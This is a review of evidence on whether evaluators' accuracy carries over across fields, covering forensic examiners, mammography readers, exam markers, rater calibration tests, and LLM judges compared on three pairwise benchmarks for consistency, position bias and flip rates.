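Each group of examiners did best in its own field, but every group outscored the novices in every field. On faces and fingerprints, examiners from other fields outscored novices by about half as much as the specialists did. On cartridge cases they did so by about four-fifths as much, though scores there were so high that the specialists could not have scored much higher than the other examiners.

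The results of Growns and colleagues are compatible with those of Searston and Tangen, though they seem to conflict. Growns and colleagues found that examiners from other fields beat novices at faces by 0.42 standard deviations. In Searston and Tangen's experiments, the fingerprint examiners' advantage on faces was 0.70 and 0.16 standard deviations, an average of 0.43. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks and the orientation of the faces differed. But with 16 people in each group, an experiment has only about a one in five chance of detecting an advantage of that size, so Searston and Tangen's results are weak evidence against a moderate general advantage.

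The general advantage may come from natural talent rather than training, since people who are good at matching may choose forensic work. Growns and colleagues note that trainees' skill before training predicts how well they later compare fingerprints. Growns and colleagues also asked examiners only about their primary discipline, so some may have had experience in another, which might explain why the 13 face examiners did so much better at fingerprints than the firearms examiners.

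### Better as a group, unpredictable as individuals

The 2024 study found that examiners as a group outperformed novices outside their own field, but the examiners who did best in their field were not the best outside it (the correlation between the two scores was −0.09). Growns and colleagues suggest that training may bring everyone in a field close to the same high standard, which would narrow the range of scores and hide a real relationship.

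The way the study combined disciplines could also hide a link between examiners' accuracy in their own field and in others. Growns and colleagues standardized all scores using the novices' average and standard deviation. Fingerprint examiners scored about 4 standard deviations above novices in their own field and averaged 0.7 above them in the other two. Face examiners scored only 0.8 above novices in their own field but averaged 2.0 above them elsewhere. Pooling these groups lowers the correlation, even if the better fingerprint examiners are also better at faces. The opposite happened when the school added fifty weak evaluators to its sample, and the correlation rose to 0.76.

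Searston and Tangen's data don't settle whether examiners who are more accurate on fingerprints are also more accurate on faces. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. With 16 examiners, the confidence intervals run from about −0.46 to 0.53 and from 0.03 to 0.81, so the underlying correlation could easily be the same in both experiments.

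A laboratory that needs someone to compare fingerprints should therefore look first at the field in which candidates trained. If scores are roughly normal, only about one in 20 examiners from other fields would do as well on fingerprints as the average fingerprint examiner, while about one in three would do as well on faces or cartridge cases as the average specialist in those materials. The difference is probably due to how much specialist knowledge each material requires. Novices can match faces fairly well but are close to guessing on fingerprints, so most of the skill of comparing fingerprints has to be learned.

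### From the test set to the clinic

An expert's test results may not predict performance at work, even when the subject stays the same. Breast screening is a good field in which to study this because radiologists read the same kind of image in both settings. It also needs tests, because it can take years to learn from clinical records whether a radiologist misses too many cancers. About seven in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so a radiologist who reads 2,000 examinations a year sees only about 14 cases.

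Rutter and Taplin (1999), in *Assessing Mammographers' Accuracy*, compared the two settings for 27 radiologists at an American health organization. The test had 113 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. The clinical records covered an average of 1,890 mammograms per radiologist. To separate accuracy from a general readiness to flag mammograms, Rutter and Taplin used the model

log odds of flagging a mammogram = θ + αD

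where D is ½ if the woman has cancer and −½ if she doesn't. A radiologist with a high θ flags more mammograms of both kinds. A radiologist with a high α is better at telling them apart.

The model's estimates imply that a typical radiologist was more accurate in the clinic, catching 90% of cancers and clearing 89% of healthy women, compared with about 83% and 85% on the test. Rutter and Taplin had deliberately made the test harder by including more mammograms that the original readers had got wrong.

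The radiologists' ranking by accuracy did not seem to carry over from the test to the clinic, as accuracy in the two settings correlated at −0.03. Readiness to flag correlated at 0.22. Both correlations are uncertain, but the pattern resembles Crow and Hammond's finding that rating habits were more stable than skill. The proportion of healthy women each radiologist cleared correlated at 0.41 between settings, but Rutter and Taplin attribute this to differences in readiness to flag.

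Noise could explain much of the missing correlation. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.48 to 0.45, which includes the correlation of 0.33 that the school expected between its history and biology tests. Some radiologists had seen only one or two cancers in the clinic. On the test, the proportion of cancers caught varied between radiologists with a standard deviation of about 5 points, no more than chance could produce with 30 cancers. A test that barely separates radiologists can't predict which of them will do better at work. The radiologists also worked for the same organization, and many of them discussed difficult cases together, which may have made them more alike.

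Larger samples show a weak link between performance on a test set and performance in practice. Among 536 readers in Britain's national screening program, the rate of missed cancers on the PERFORMS test set correlated at 0.23 with the rate in practice. If scores are roughly normal, then of two readers, the one who misses fewer cancers on the test will also miss fewer in practice about 57% of the time. Smaller studies have found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 on some measures and none on others, and *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (2017) describes the evidence as inconsistent.

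### The same reader and the same image

Clinical work and tests usually involve different images, so a weak correlation between them might reflect the choice of images rather than the setting. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) addressed this by having nine radiologists reread in the laboratory mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Accuracy and the spread between readers can therefore differ between settings even when the images are the same.

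In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten readers in Australia reread 200 of their own past examinations. Their overall scores tended to be higher on the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what earlier studies had found, although few of the differences were significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in the earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had extra help there, such as computer-aided detection or ultrasound images.

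The selection of cases may also explain the higher test scores. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader 10 cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and 10 the reader had missed. This fixed the clinical detection rate for these cases at about 50%, far below what these readers would normally achieve. If some of the misses were momentary lapses, the readers would probably do better the second time in any setting.

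The more useful result is how closely each reader's second verdicts matched the first. Soh and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W. For two sets of readings, W is 0.5 when the sets are unrelated and 1 when they rank the cases in the same order. Doubling W and subtracting 1 gives a rank correlation.

| Comparison | Kendall's W | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratory readings, same conditions | 0.77 | 0.54 |
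| Clinic and test in the reader's usual workplace | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinic and laboratory test | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinic and laboratory test without earlier mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The first row comes from a different group of five readers, so the comparison is rough. Still, agreement was only slightly lower when readers moved from the clinic to a test than when nothing changed, so most of the disagreement came from their ordinary inconsistency. Removing the woman's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use to look for changes, seems to have mattered more than moving to a laboratory.

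These results suggest that a test should give evaluators the same information they have at work, because a test that withholds it may measure a somewhat different skill. They don't show that the best readers on a test are the best in the clinic, since Soh and colleagues compared each reader's verdicts only with that reader's earlier ones.

### Accuracy by profession

Experts in some fields are much more accurate on average than experts in others. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* combined 29 studies, covering 1,032 people and 43 judgment tasks in fields such as medicine, business, education and psychology. It measured accuracy as the correlation between people's judgments and the true values. The overall average was 0.42, and field averages ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a group of other professions.

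It would be a mistake to conclude that psychologists are worse judges. The lens model treats a judgment as a weighted combination of cues, such as a patient's symptoms or a company's sales figures. If a weighted sum of the cues captures everything useful that the judge knows, the equation reduces to

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting. Rₑ, which does not depend on the judge, is how well the cues can predict the outcome.

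Suppose a judge has a G of 0.8 and an Rₛ of 0.9 in two fields, but Rₑ is 0.31 in one and 0.81 in the other. The judge's accuracy will be 0.22 in the first field and 0.58 in the second. These invented values reproduce the whole gap in the meta-analysis with no difference in skill. In practice skill probably differs too, but we can't tell by how much from the averages alone.

In the model of the fifty evaluators, differences like these are part of the domain effect. They don't show whether an evaluator who is better than others in one field will also be better in another, because the studies tested different people in different fields.

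### Which boundaries stop transfer

For these experts, a change of material seems to matter more than a change of task. Fingerprint examiners far outperformed novices on an unfamiliar search task when it used fingerprints. When they did their familiar matching task with material from another field, they lost part of their advantage, and the size of the loss depended on the material. Radiologists had no apparent advantage when searching for Waldo, where both the material and the kind of target were unfamiliar.

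Forecasting seemed to show the reverse, probably because skill with probabilities helps on every topic. A fingerprint examiner's accuracy depends more on having seen thousands of fingerprints, and that knowledge still helps when the question about the prints changes.

An evaluator's reliability therefore stops transferring when the evaluator can no longer use the knowledge that made it accurate. This point need not fall between two professions or school subjects. Expertise in modern cars apparently does not carry over to antique ones, while face examiners also do well with cartridge cases.

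A school choosing chemistry markers needs to work out how much chemistry they must know to recognize a correct answer. A history teacher could probably check one-word answers against a list, but might accept a fluent but wrong explanation of why a reaction releases heat. A detailed mark scheme may supply some of the missing knowledge. Where it doesn't, the school would probably do better with an average marker who knows chemistry than with an excellent one who knows only history.

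## Mark schemes and qualification tests in exam marking

A mark scheme lists what earns each mark, so a marker may be able to recognize a correct answer without knowing why it is correct. If so, a careful marker with a good scheme could be accurate in any subject. Developers hope for the same when they give an LLM judge a reference solution. This matters to English exam boards because they are short of examiners and can use on-screen marking to send each question on a paper to a different marker. Researchers at exam boards and testing companies have also studied whether a short test can show who will mark accurately.

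### Graduates who had never marked an exam

*The 'Marking Expertise' projects* (Suto and Nádas, 2007) compared two kinds of marker on mathematics and physics questions from the GCSE, which students in England take at about 16. The "experts" had both taught and marked. The "graduates" had a relevant degree but had done neither. The study treated the marks of a Principal Examiner, the senior examiner who leads the marking, as correct.

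After a training meeting, the two groups' accuracy differed significantly on one of 20 mathematics questions and two of 13 physics questions, and these differences were small. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 33 questions.

The study had only six experts and six graduates in each subject, so it could easily have missed moderate differences on single questions. The averages over all questions are more informative. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) reports how often each group's marks exactly matched the Principal Examiner's.

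| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics experts | 90% | 89% |
| Mathematics graduates | 84% | 88% |
| Physics experts | 83% | 85% |
| Physics graduates | 76% | 84% |

The graduates started six or seven points behind and finished one point behind. Most of their gain came on questions where a marker has to evaluate the student's answer instead of looking for a particular word or number. On those questions, physics graduates went from 67% to 77% and mathematics graduates from 79% to 87%. The meeting took five to six hours and covered every question, so the written scheme was probably not enough on its own. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because the study had no untrained group for comparison.

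The experts were fairly accurate even before the meeting, although they had never marked about half of these questions. Suto and colleagues suggest that experts may have more transferable skill within their subject than researchers had assumed.

A marker who has a mark scheme and some training apparently doesn't need teaching or marking experience. This study couldn't test whether a marker needs subject knowledge, because all the graduates had a relevant degree.

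### Markers who had not studied biology

A later study, *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008), did include people from outside the subject. It had about 40 people mark 23 questions from an international GCSE in biology, with 50 student responses to each question. The table shows how often each group agreed exactly with the Principal Examiner.

| Group | Agreement |
|---|---|
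| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers with no marking experience | 92% |
| Biology graduates with no teaching or marking experience | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects, also without experience | 88% |
| People with no university education, also without experience | 87% |

All five groups marked almost perfectly on the 13 questions that needed only simple strategies, such as matching a letter or number to the mark scheme. The differences between groups came from the other ten, more complex questions. If the groups did equally well on the simple questions, the overall seven-point gap between examiners and non-graduates would mean a gap of about 16 points on the complex ones.

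Studying biology at university seems to explain very little of that gap. Biology graduates were one point more accurate than other graduates overall, which would be about two points on the complex questions. But this was a school exam, and graduates in other subjects may remember some biology from school, so the result doesn't show that they could mark a university biology paper.

Suto and Nádas conclude that education matters more than experience for marking accuracy, and that a marker's highest qualification in any subject predicts it better than their highest qualification in biology. They suggest the key skill is following instructions and reading the mark scheme as its author intended. If they are right, much of a marker's accuracy should carry over between subjects.

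The group averages don't obviously support this ranking. Graduates without a biology degree average one point higher than non-graduates, and biology graduates average one point higher still. Teaching experience seems to add three points and marking experience two. Suto and Nádas reply that the experienced markers also tended to be better educated. They used statistical models to separate the two effects, but that separation can't be very secure with so few markers.

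The finding that complex questions are different is firmer. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) reports that a 2011 article by Suto, Nádas and Bell on marking a biology exam also found that the link between education and accuracy depended on how complex a question was to mark. This makes sense, since markers made hardly any errors on the simple questions, which left little room for education to improve accuracy.

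Trials with clerical markers also suggest that a mark scheme can replace subject knowledge on simple questions. *Can we predict who will be a reliable marker?* (Meadows, 2006) describes a chemistry pilot by AQA, an English exam board, in which clerical marking of carefully chosen questions appeared to be a reliable alternative to marking by experienced examiners. Meadows concludes from a wider review that the research doesn't support selecting examiners by subject knowledge and teaching experience, though she thinks a marker's background probably matters more for some types of question than for others.

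Even on essays, where a mark scheme can't list every acceptable answer, specialists can have only a small advantage. Meadows cites a 1980 study in which professors of English and of other disciplines marked two English essays. The English professors' marks were slightly more reliable, but the choice of essay question made more difference than the choice of marker.

### Biologists marking physics

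An exam that combines several sciences is the closest case to the school's problem of moving a marker from history to chemistry. AQA's GCSE Science A covers biology, chemistry and physics in one paper, and the same examiners mark all three. Pointer (2014), in *Who should mark our science exams?*, used the board's "seeds", responses already marked by senior examiners that the board mixes into each examiner's normal work. He concentrated on the 125 seeds that were hardest to mark, where any effect of specialism should be easiest to see.

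Examiners who specialized in biology had about a 93% chance of correctly marking a response of average difficulty, whether it was about biology, chemistry or physics. The results for chemists and physicists varied more by subject, but all the confidence intervals overlapped. Pointer concludes that the examiners were equally well suited to all three sciences.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out modest differences. These examiners had also all chosen to mark a combined paper, so those who felt weak in another science may have stayed away. They were marking neighboring subjects at a level they may well have studied themselves, so the result may not extend to more distant subjects, such as a history teacher marking chemistry.

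Pointer's results are also averages for groups of specialists. They suggest that the level of accuracy carries over from one science to another, but they don't show whether the best marker of biology is also the best marker of physics.

### Training on one topic and marking another

If training teaches markers how to use a scheme in general, the benefit should extend to questions the training didn't cover. Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, tested this with 24 psychology examiners, half of them new to examining. They trained the examiners on short questions about cognitive psychology and on essays from one year's exam. The examiners also marked, without training, short questions with the same structure about social psychology and similar essays from another year.

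The examiners generally became more accurate on both sets, so they had apparently learned something they could use elsewhere. Half of them attended a meeting and half received only written explanations and a phone call, but the meeting made little difference.

Practice could again explain some of the improvement, since every examiner received training. Raikes and colleagues also deliberately chose very similar questions. Even among the questions covered in training, accuracy fell on the only one worth four marks.

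The level of detail in a mark scheme may also matter. Palermo analyzed the marking of American English tests that had "research" questions, about analyzing information or using evidence, and writing questions. Each research question had its own scoring guide, while the writing questions shared general guides. Writing scores were 0.044 points further from the accepted scores than research scores were, and the average error across both kinds was 0.16 points. Palermo thinks the general guides gave raters less direction, but adds that quality of writing is more subjective than use of evidence. The difference therefore can't all be credited to the guides.

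### What a ten-response test can detect

Testing organizations usually make raters pass a short qualification or "calibration" test before they score real answers. *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011) studied such tests for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. Forty-five raters scored 75 responses to a retired essay prompt as a calibration test, then another 100 responses to the same prompt. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. Longer tests predicted later accuracy better, but even tests of ten responses correlated reasonably well with it.

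A ten-response test gave raters the same pass or fail result as the full 75-response test 87% of the time. This figure measures agreement between two calibration tests, not how well the short test predicts which raters will go on to score well. That level of agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.74 if half the raters pass each test, but only 0.49 if 85% do.

Ricker-Pedley also examined a stricter rule that fails any rater who gives a badly wrong score. Calibration results under this rule correlated better with later accuracy, but short tests became much worse at classifying raters. Plausibly, this is because a serious mistake suggests that a rater will be less accurate later, but whether a rater makes one in ten responses is largely luck.

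The tests in Palermo's study were about as short. To pass, a rater had to match the accepted score on at least seven of ten responses, and had two attempts with different responses. If a rater's errors are independent, the chance of passing at least once is as follows.

| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 99% |

The real chances of passing would be somewhat lower, because a rater automatically failed a set if any score was two points off on the three-point scale. Still, a test like this mainly removes very poor raters and lets many mediocre ones through.

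In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016), people with little or no rating experience scored 20 essays with immediate feedback, and this session also served as their qualification test. The 14 who passed went on to score other essays, with similar reliability and validity to 16 expert raters. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so it doesn't show that 20 essays are enough to train anyone.

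### Why 3% can be a large difference

Palermo's study is much larger than the others, with 644,670 scores by 1,329 raters. The raters scored short written answers from 0 to 2, and the testing company mixed in answers that experts had already scored. Palermo measured each error as the distance between the rater's score and the experts' score, then divided the variance in these errors among several sources.

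| Source | Share of the variance in errors |
|---|---|
| Individual responses | 22% |
| Raters | 3% |
| Test items | 3% |
| Teams of raters | 1% |
| Everything else | 71% |

The 3% is compatible with large differences in accuracy between raters, because it describes single scores, which are usually either right or one point off. Suppose half the raters get 10% of responses wrong and the other half get 22% wrong, always by one point. The second group makes more than twice as many mistakes, yet the difference between the groups accounts for only 3% of the variance. Even the worse raters get most responses right, so most of the variance is between right and wrong scores from the same rater.

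Palermo's own estimates imply differences of this size. The variance between raters was 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A rater one standard deviation better than average would have an average error of about 0.10, and a rater one standard deviation worse would have an average error of about 0.23. Palermo could identify 273 raters as more accurate than average and 221 as less accurate. Together these are 37% of all raters, far more than chance would produce.

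Differences between raters become easier to see over more responses, as luck averages out. If we treat all the variation from responses and "everything else" as luck, raters account for about 23% of the variance in average errors over ten responses and 75% over 100. Scores on a ten-response test would therefore correlate at only about 0.48 with raters' long-run accuracy, even if the test and the job were identical.

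The 3% also describes only people who passed selection. Every rater had a four-year degree, and those who failed to qualify aren't in the data. Palermo suggests that training, qualification and monitoring had already reduced the differences between raters. Differences among all applicants were probably larger, so the 3% isn't good evidence that selection is unnecessary.

This restriction of range also helps to explain why qualification scores predicted so little. A rater whose agreement on the qualification sets was ten percentage points higher had an expected error in later scoring that was lower by no more than about 0.01 points. Raters who had given a score two points off during qualification, but still passed on another set, later had errors 0.02 points larger on average. Scoring experience, level of degree and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference. The result for degrees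 is compatible with the biology study, because the non-graduates in that study could not have been raters for Palermo's tests.

### One item at a time

Neither Ricker-Pedley nor Palermo shows whether a qualification carries over to a new task. Ricker-Pedley used the same essay prompt for calibration and later scoring, and Palermo's raters scored only items they had qualified for. A rater who does well in both the initial test and later scoring may be good at scoring in general, or may just understand that particular item.

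Palermo's 71% doesn't settle this either, because the statistical model doesn't separate a rater's strengths and weaknesses on particular items from momentary lapses.

Testing programs generally don't rely on transfer. In the program Palermo studied, raters qualified separately for each research item. For writing, they had to qualify after training on a guide for one purpose and grade range, such as narratives by younger students. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes similar precautions at ETS, which runs the GRE. McClellan says raters need training for the particular test or item as well as knowledge of the subject. They recalibrate before every shift, and anyone who fails twice can't score during that shift.

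Raters may not need to recalibrate every day. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibrating on the first day seemed to last for at least three days of scoring. This is evidence that a qualification lasts over time. Accuracy may have depended on which of two types of prompt a rater scored, but each rater scored only one type, so the study doesn't show whether a qualification extends to another type.

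Even for the same item, a monitoring test can be easier than the actual marking. McClellan explains that ETS chooses its pre-scored monitoring responses as clear examples of each score, so they don't represent borderline cases. A rater could score them accurately and still be unreliable on borderline answers.

In a 2007 study, Suto and Nádas found that physics markers who were more accurate on simple questions were also more accurate on complex ones, and they suggest that boards could use simple questions to screen markers. They found no such overall relationship in mathematics. The physics result also depends on very few errors, since the average marker disagreed with the Principal Examiner on only about two of the 200 responses to simple questions (50 for each of four questions). A board would do better to screen markers with the complex questions it wants them to mark.

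## How language-model judges rank across subjects and kinds of judgment

Testing programs usually make human raters qualify again for each new kind of question. Researchers can test LLM judges more broadly because every judge can mark the same thousands of cases. They can then check whether the judge that is best on one kind of case is also best on another. Norman and colleagues did this in March and April 2026 with 21 judges and three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. The judges ranked in much the same order on two of the benchmarks, but rather differently on the third, MT-Bench.

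### Preferred answers and correct answers

In each benchmark, a judge compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The benchmarks differ in what makes a choice count as correct.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Accepted answer | Kappa of the 21 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | The response that people preferred, or a tie | 0.376 to 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | The response that is objectively correct | 0.271 to 0.875 |
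| RewardBench | 2,981 | The "chosen" response over the "rejected" one | 0.616 to 0.898 |

MT-Bench has preference labels and JudgeBench has correctness labels. RewardBench falls between the two because its labels mark which response is preferable, but many of the rejected responses contain a checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

RewardBench was nearly excluded from the comparison because the standard program for loading it puts the chosen response first in every pair. With that ordering, a judge's agreement with the labels equals the rate at which it picks the first response. The agreement expected by chance is the same rate, so kappa is zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues had predicted that RewardBench would be useless for this reason, but randomizing the order fixed the problem.

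The table below gives the kappa of ten of the judges on each benchmark, with their rank among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
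| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranks 12 places higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Eleven of the 21 judges rank at least four places higher on one benchmark than on another.

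Norman and colleagues don't report how strongly the rankings correlate, but one can calculate it from their published scores. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Benchmarks compared | Judges ranked by kappa | Judges ranked by percentage of matches, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.51 | 0.63 |
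| MT-Bench and RewardBench | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 0.89 | 0.88 |

When judges are ranked by kappa, 86% of pairs are in the same order on JudgeBench as on RewardBench, but only 68% are in the same order on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. RewardBench scores are therefore a much better guide than MT-Bench scores for choosing a judge to pick out correct answers.

The simplest explanation is that recognizing the better answer and predicting what people will like are partly different skills. Results from three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, fit this explanation. Their kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the correct answer, but barely changed on MT-Bench, which tests whether it matches people's preferences (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). People also disagree about which response they prefer, which probably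 limits how well any judge can do on MT-Bench.

### How far to trust the difference between labels

The second column of correlations narrows the gap between MT-Bench and the other benchmarks, and the reason is probably ties. All the judges matched between 79% and 85% of the MT-Bench labels when ties were left out, yet their kappas are only about 0.4 to 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute this difference to chance agreement. But if people and judges used the three verdicts (first response, second response, tie) equally often, chance agreement would be 1/3, and 85% agreement would give

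κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

The kappas apparently include pairs that people called a tie. Picking a winner in such a pair lowers a judge's kappa but not its percentage agreement. The difference between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks is therefore partly about recognizing ties, which matters little to a school that wants answers marked right or wrong.

The MT-Bench scores are also close together. The judges ranked 7th and 17th differ by only 0.027 in kappa, so a slightly different set of questions could have moved Minimax M2.7 up several places. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the 2,391 comparisons were independent, the standard error of one judge's kappa would be about 0.015, while the standard deviation across judges is about 0.033. Noise would account for roughly a fifth of the variance, and correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.51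 to about 0.6. The true noise is probably somewhat larger, because many comparisons share a question.

A more serious doubt is whether the pattern holds for recent models. Norman and colleagues put ten of the judges in a tier of frontier models and open-source systems, all released between August 2025 and March 2026. The correlations calculated for these ten judges are quite different from those for the other eleven.

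| Benchmarks compared | Ten frontier and open-source judges | Other eleven judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| MT-Bench and RewardBench | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Among the ten, JudgeBench's ranking correlates about as well with MT-Bench's as with RewardBench's. So the evidence that judging preference and judging correctness take different skills comes mainly from the other eleven judges, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, which matched people's preferences well but often couldn't tell which answer was right. These correlations are very uncertain because each group is so small. Still, the 0.89 correlation for all 21 judges is partly due to mixing strong and weak models, as happened with the school's correlation when it added fifty weak evaluators. The 0.89 figure therefore shouldn't be used to choose between two leading models.

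Norman and colleagues also switched off or severely limited the reasoning of most of the models that normally work through a problem before answering. This kept the judges comparable, but many people who use these judges will leave the reasoning on. Reasoning is likely to help a lot on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems, so the judges might rank differently there in ordinary use. Every judge received the same instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the rankings depend on their wording.

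### Consistent judges that prefer one position

A consistent judge can still have position bias, a preference for whichever response is in a particular position. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first position half the time. Position bias is how far the judge's rate of picking the first position is from one half.

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges that were run repeatedly, but it also had the largest position bias on MT-Bench, at 0.192, which means it favored one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most consistent and had the second largest bias, at 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, at 0.002.

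A related measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which a judge changes its verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B had similar flip rates on MT-Bench, 18% and 19%, but probably for different reasons. Minimax had almost no position bias and was the least consistent judge even when the order stayed the same, so many of its flips were ordinary inconsistency. Qwen almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same.

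The flip rate also puts a ceiling on accuracy. When a judge flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. If it flips on a share f of the pairs and always picks a winner, its accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed

1 − f/2

GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, so its accuracy could be at most 81%. Its actual accuracy was 67.6%. A school that uses a judge to compare pairs of chemistry answers could calculate this ceiling without any marked answers and reject the judge if the ceiling was too low. A high ceiling wouldn't show that the judge was accurate, because a judge that always picks the worse answer never flips.

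Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges repeatedly, and their published figures suggest that judges' habits carry over between benchmarks at least as well as their accuracy does. The Spearman correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is 0.66 for flip rate and 0.67 for consistency, compared with 0.49 for kappa. With only 17 judges, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance, but they resemble the findings on human raters, whose habits were often more stable than their skill.

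A judge's flip rate can still change between benchmarks. The average rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench. This makes sense if judges tend to choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better.

If so, position bias should be related to accuracy, and it seems to be. Judges with less position bias on MT-Bench tended to have a higher kappa on JudgeBench, with a correlation of 0.61 across all 21 judges. The correlation between kappa on MT-Bench and kappa on JudgeBench was slightly lower, at 0.51, but the difference is too small to mean much. Consistency on MT-Bench was not similarly related to kappa on JudgeBench (−0.12 across 17 judges). Measuring position bias still can't replace measuring accuracy. Gemini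 2.5 Pro had the least position bias but ranked only 10th on JudgeBench, and GPT-5.4-mini also had very little but ranked 16th.

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that judges prefer longer responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for every judge. They warn that the result comes from one set of instructions and one measure of length, so it doesn't rule out a preference for length in other tasks.

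### A minimum check before using a judge

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report a measure corrected for chance, such as kappa, alongside the percentage of matches.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same cases, making sure that the system isn't returning stored responses.
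4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If consistency is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Llama 3.3 70B shows why the fourth step matters most. With a consistency of 0.954, a position bias of 0.057 and a rank of 5th on MT-Bench, it would look like a good judge until someone tested it for correctness. The fifth step is less well designed, because a position bias of 0.15 is just as harmful in a judge whose consistency is 0.94.

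The protocol also doesn't require cases from the domain where the judge will be used. Two contrasting benchmarks can show that a judge is good at only one kind of judgment, but a judge could do well on both and still be poor at marking school chemistry.

### Accuracy by subject

A judge's average performance can hide large differences between subjects. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 answers that a version of GPT-2 gave to 100 questions in five categories. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. The table compares each judge's scores with the average human score. A higher correlation and a smaller error mean closer agreement.

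| Category | LLaMA correlation | Qwen correlation | LLaMA average error | Qwen average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 | 36.0 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 | 25.5 | 18.3 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 | 26.6 | 21.7 |

Whether the same judge is better in every category depends on the measure. Qwen has the smaller average error in all five categories. But LLaMA has a much higher correlation on instruction following and a slightly higher one on writing, so it may be better at ranking answers in those two categories.

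Leniency explains most of this conflict. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high. If the school used only the average error, it would conclude that Qwen is the better judge everywhere, but part of the advantage that carried over was a difference in leniency, which a simple adjustment could reduce.

The differences between subjects are uncertain because each category's correlations are rough estimates from only 60 answers to 20 questions. Even if one treats the answers as independent, the two judges' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every category except mathematics. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards. If nearly all its reasoning answers were bad, their scores would vary little, and even a good judge might have a low correlation.

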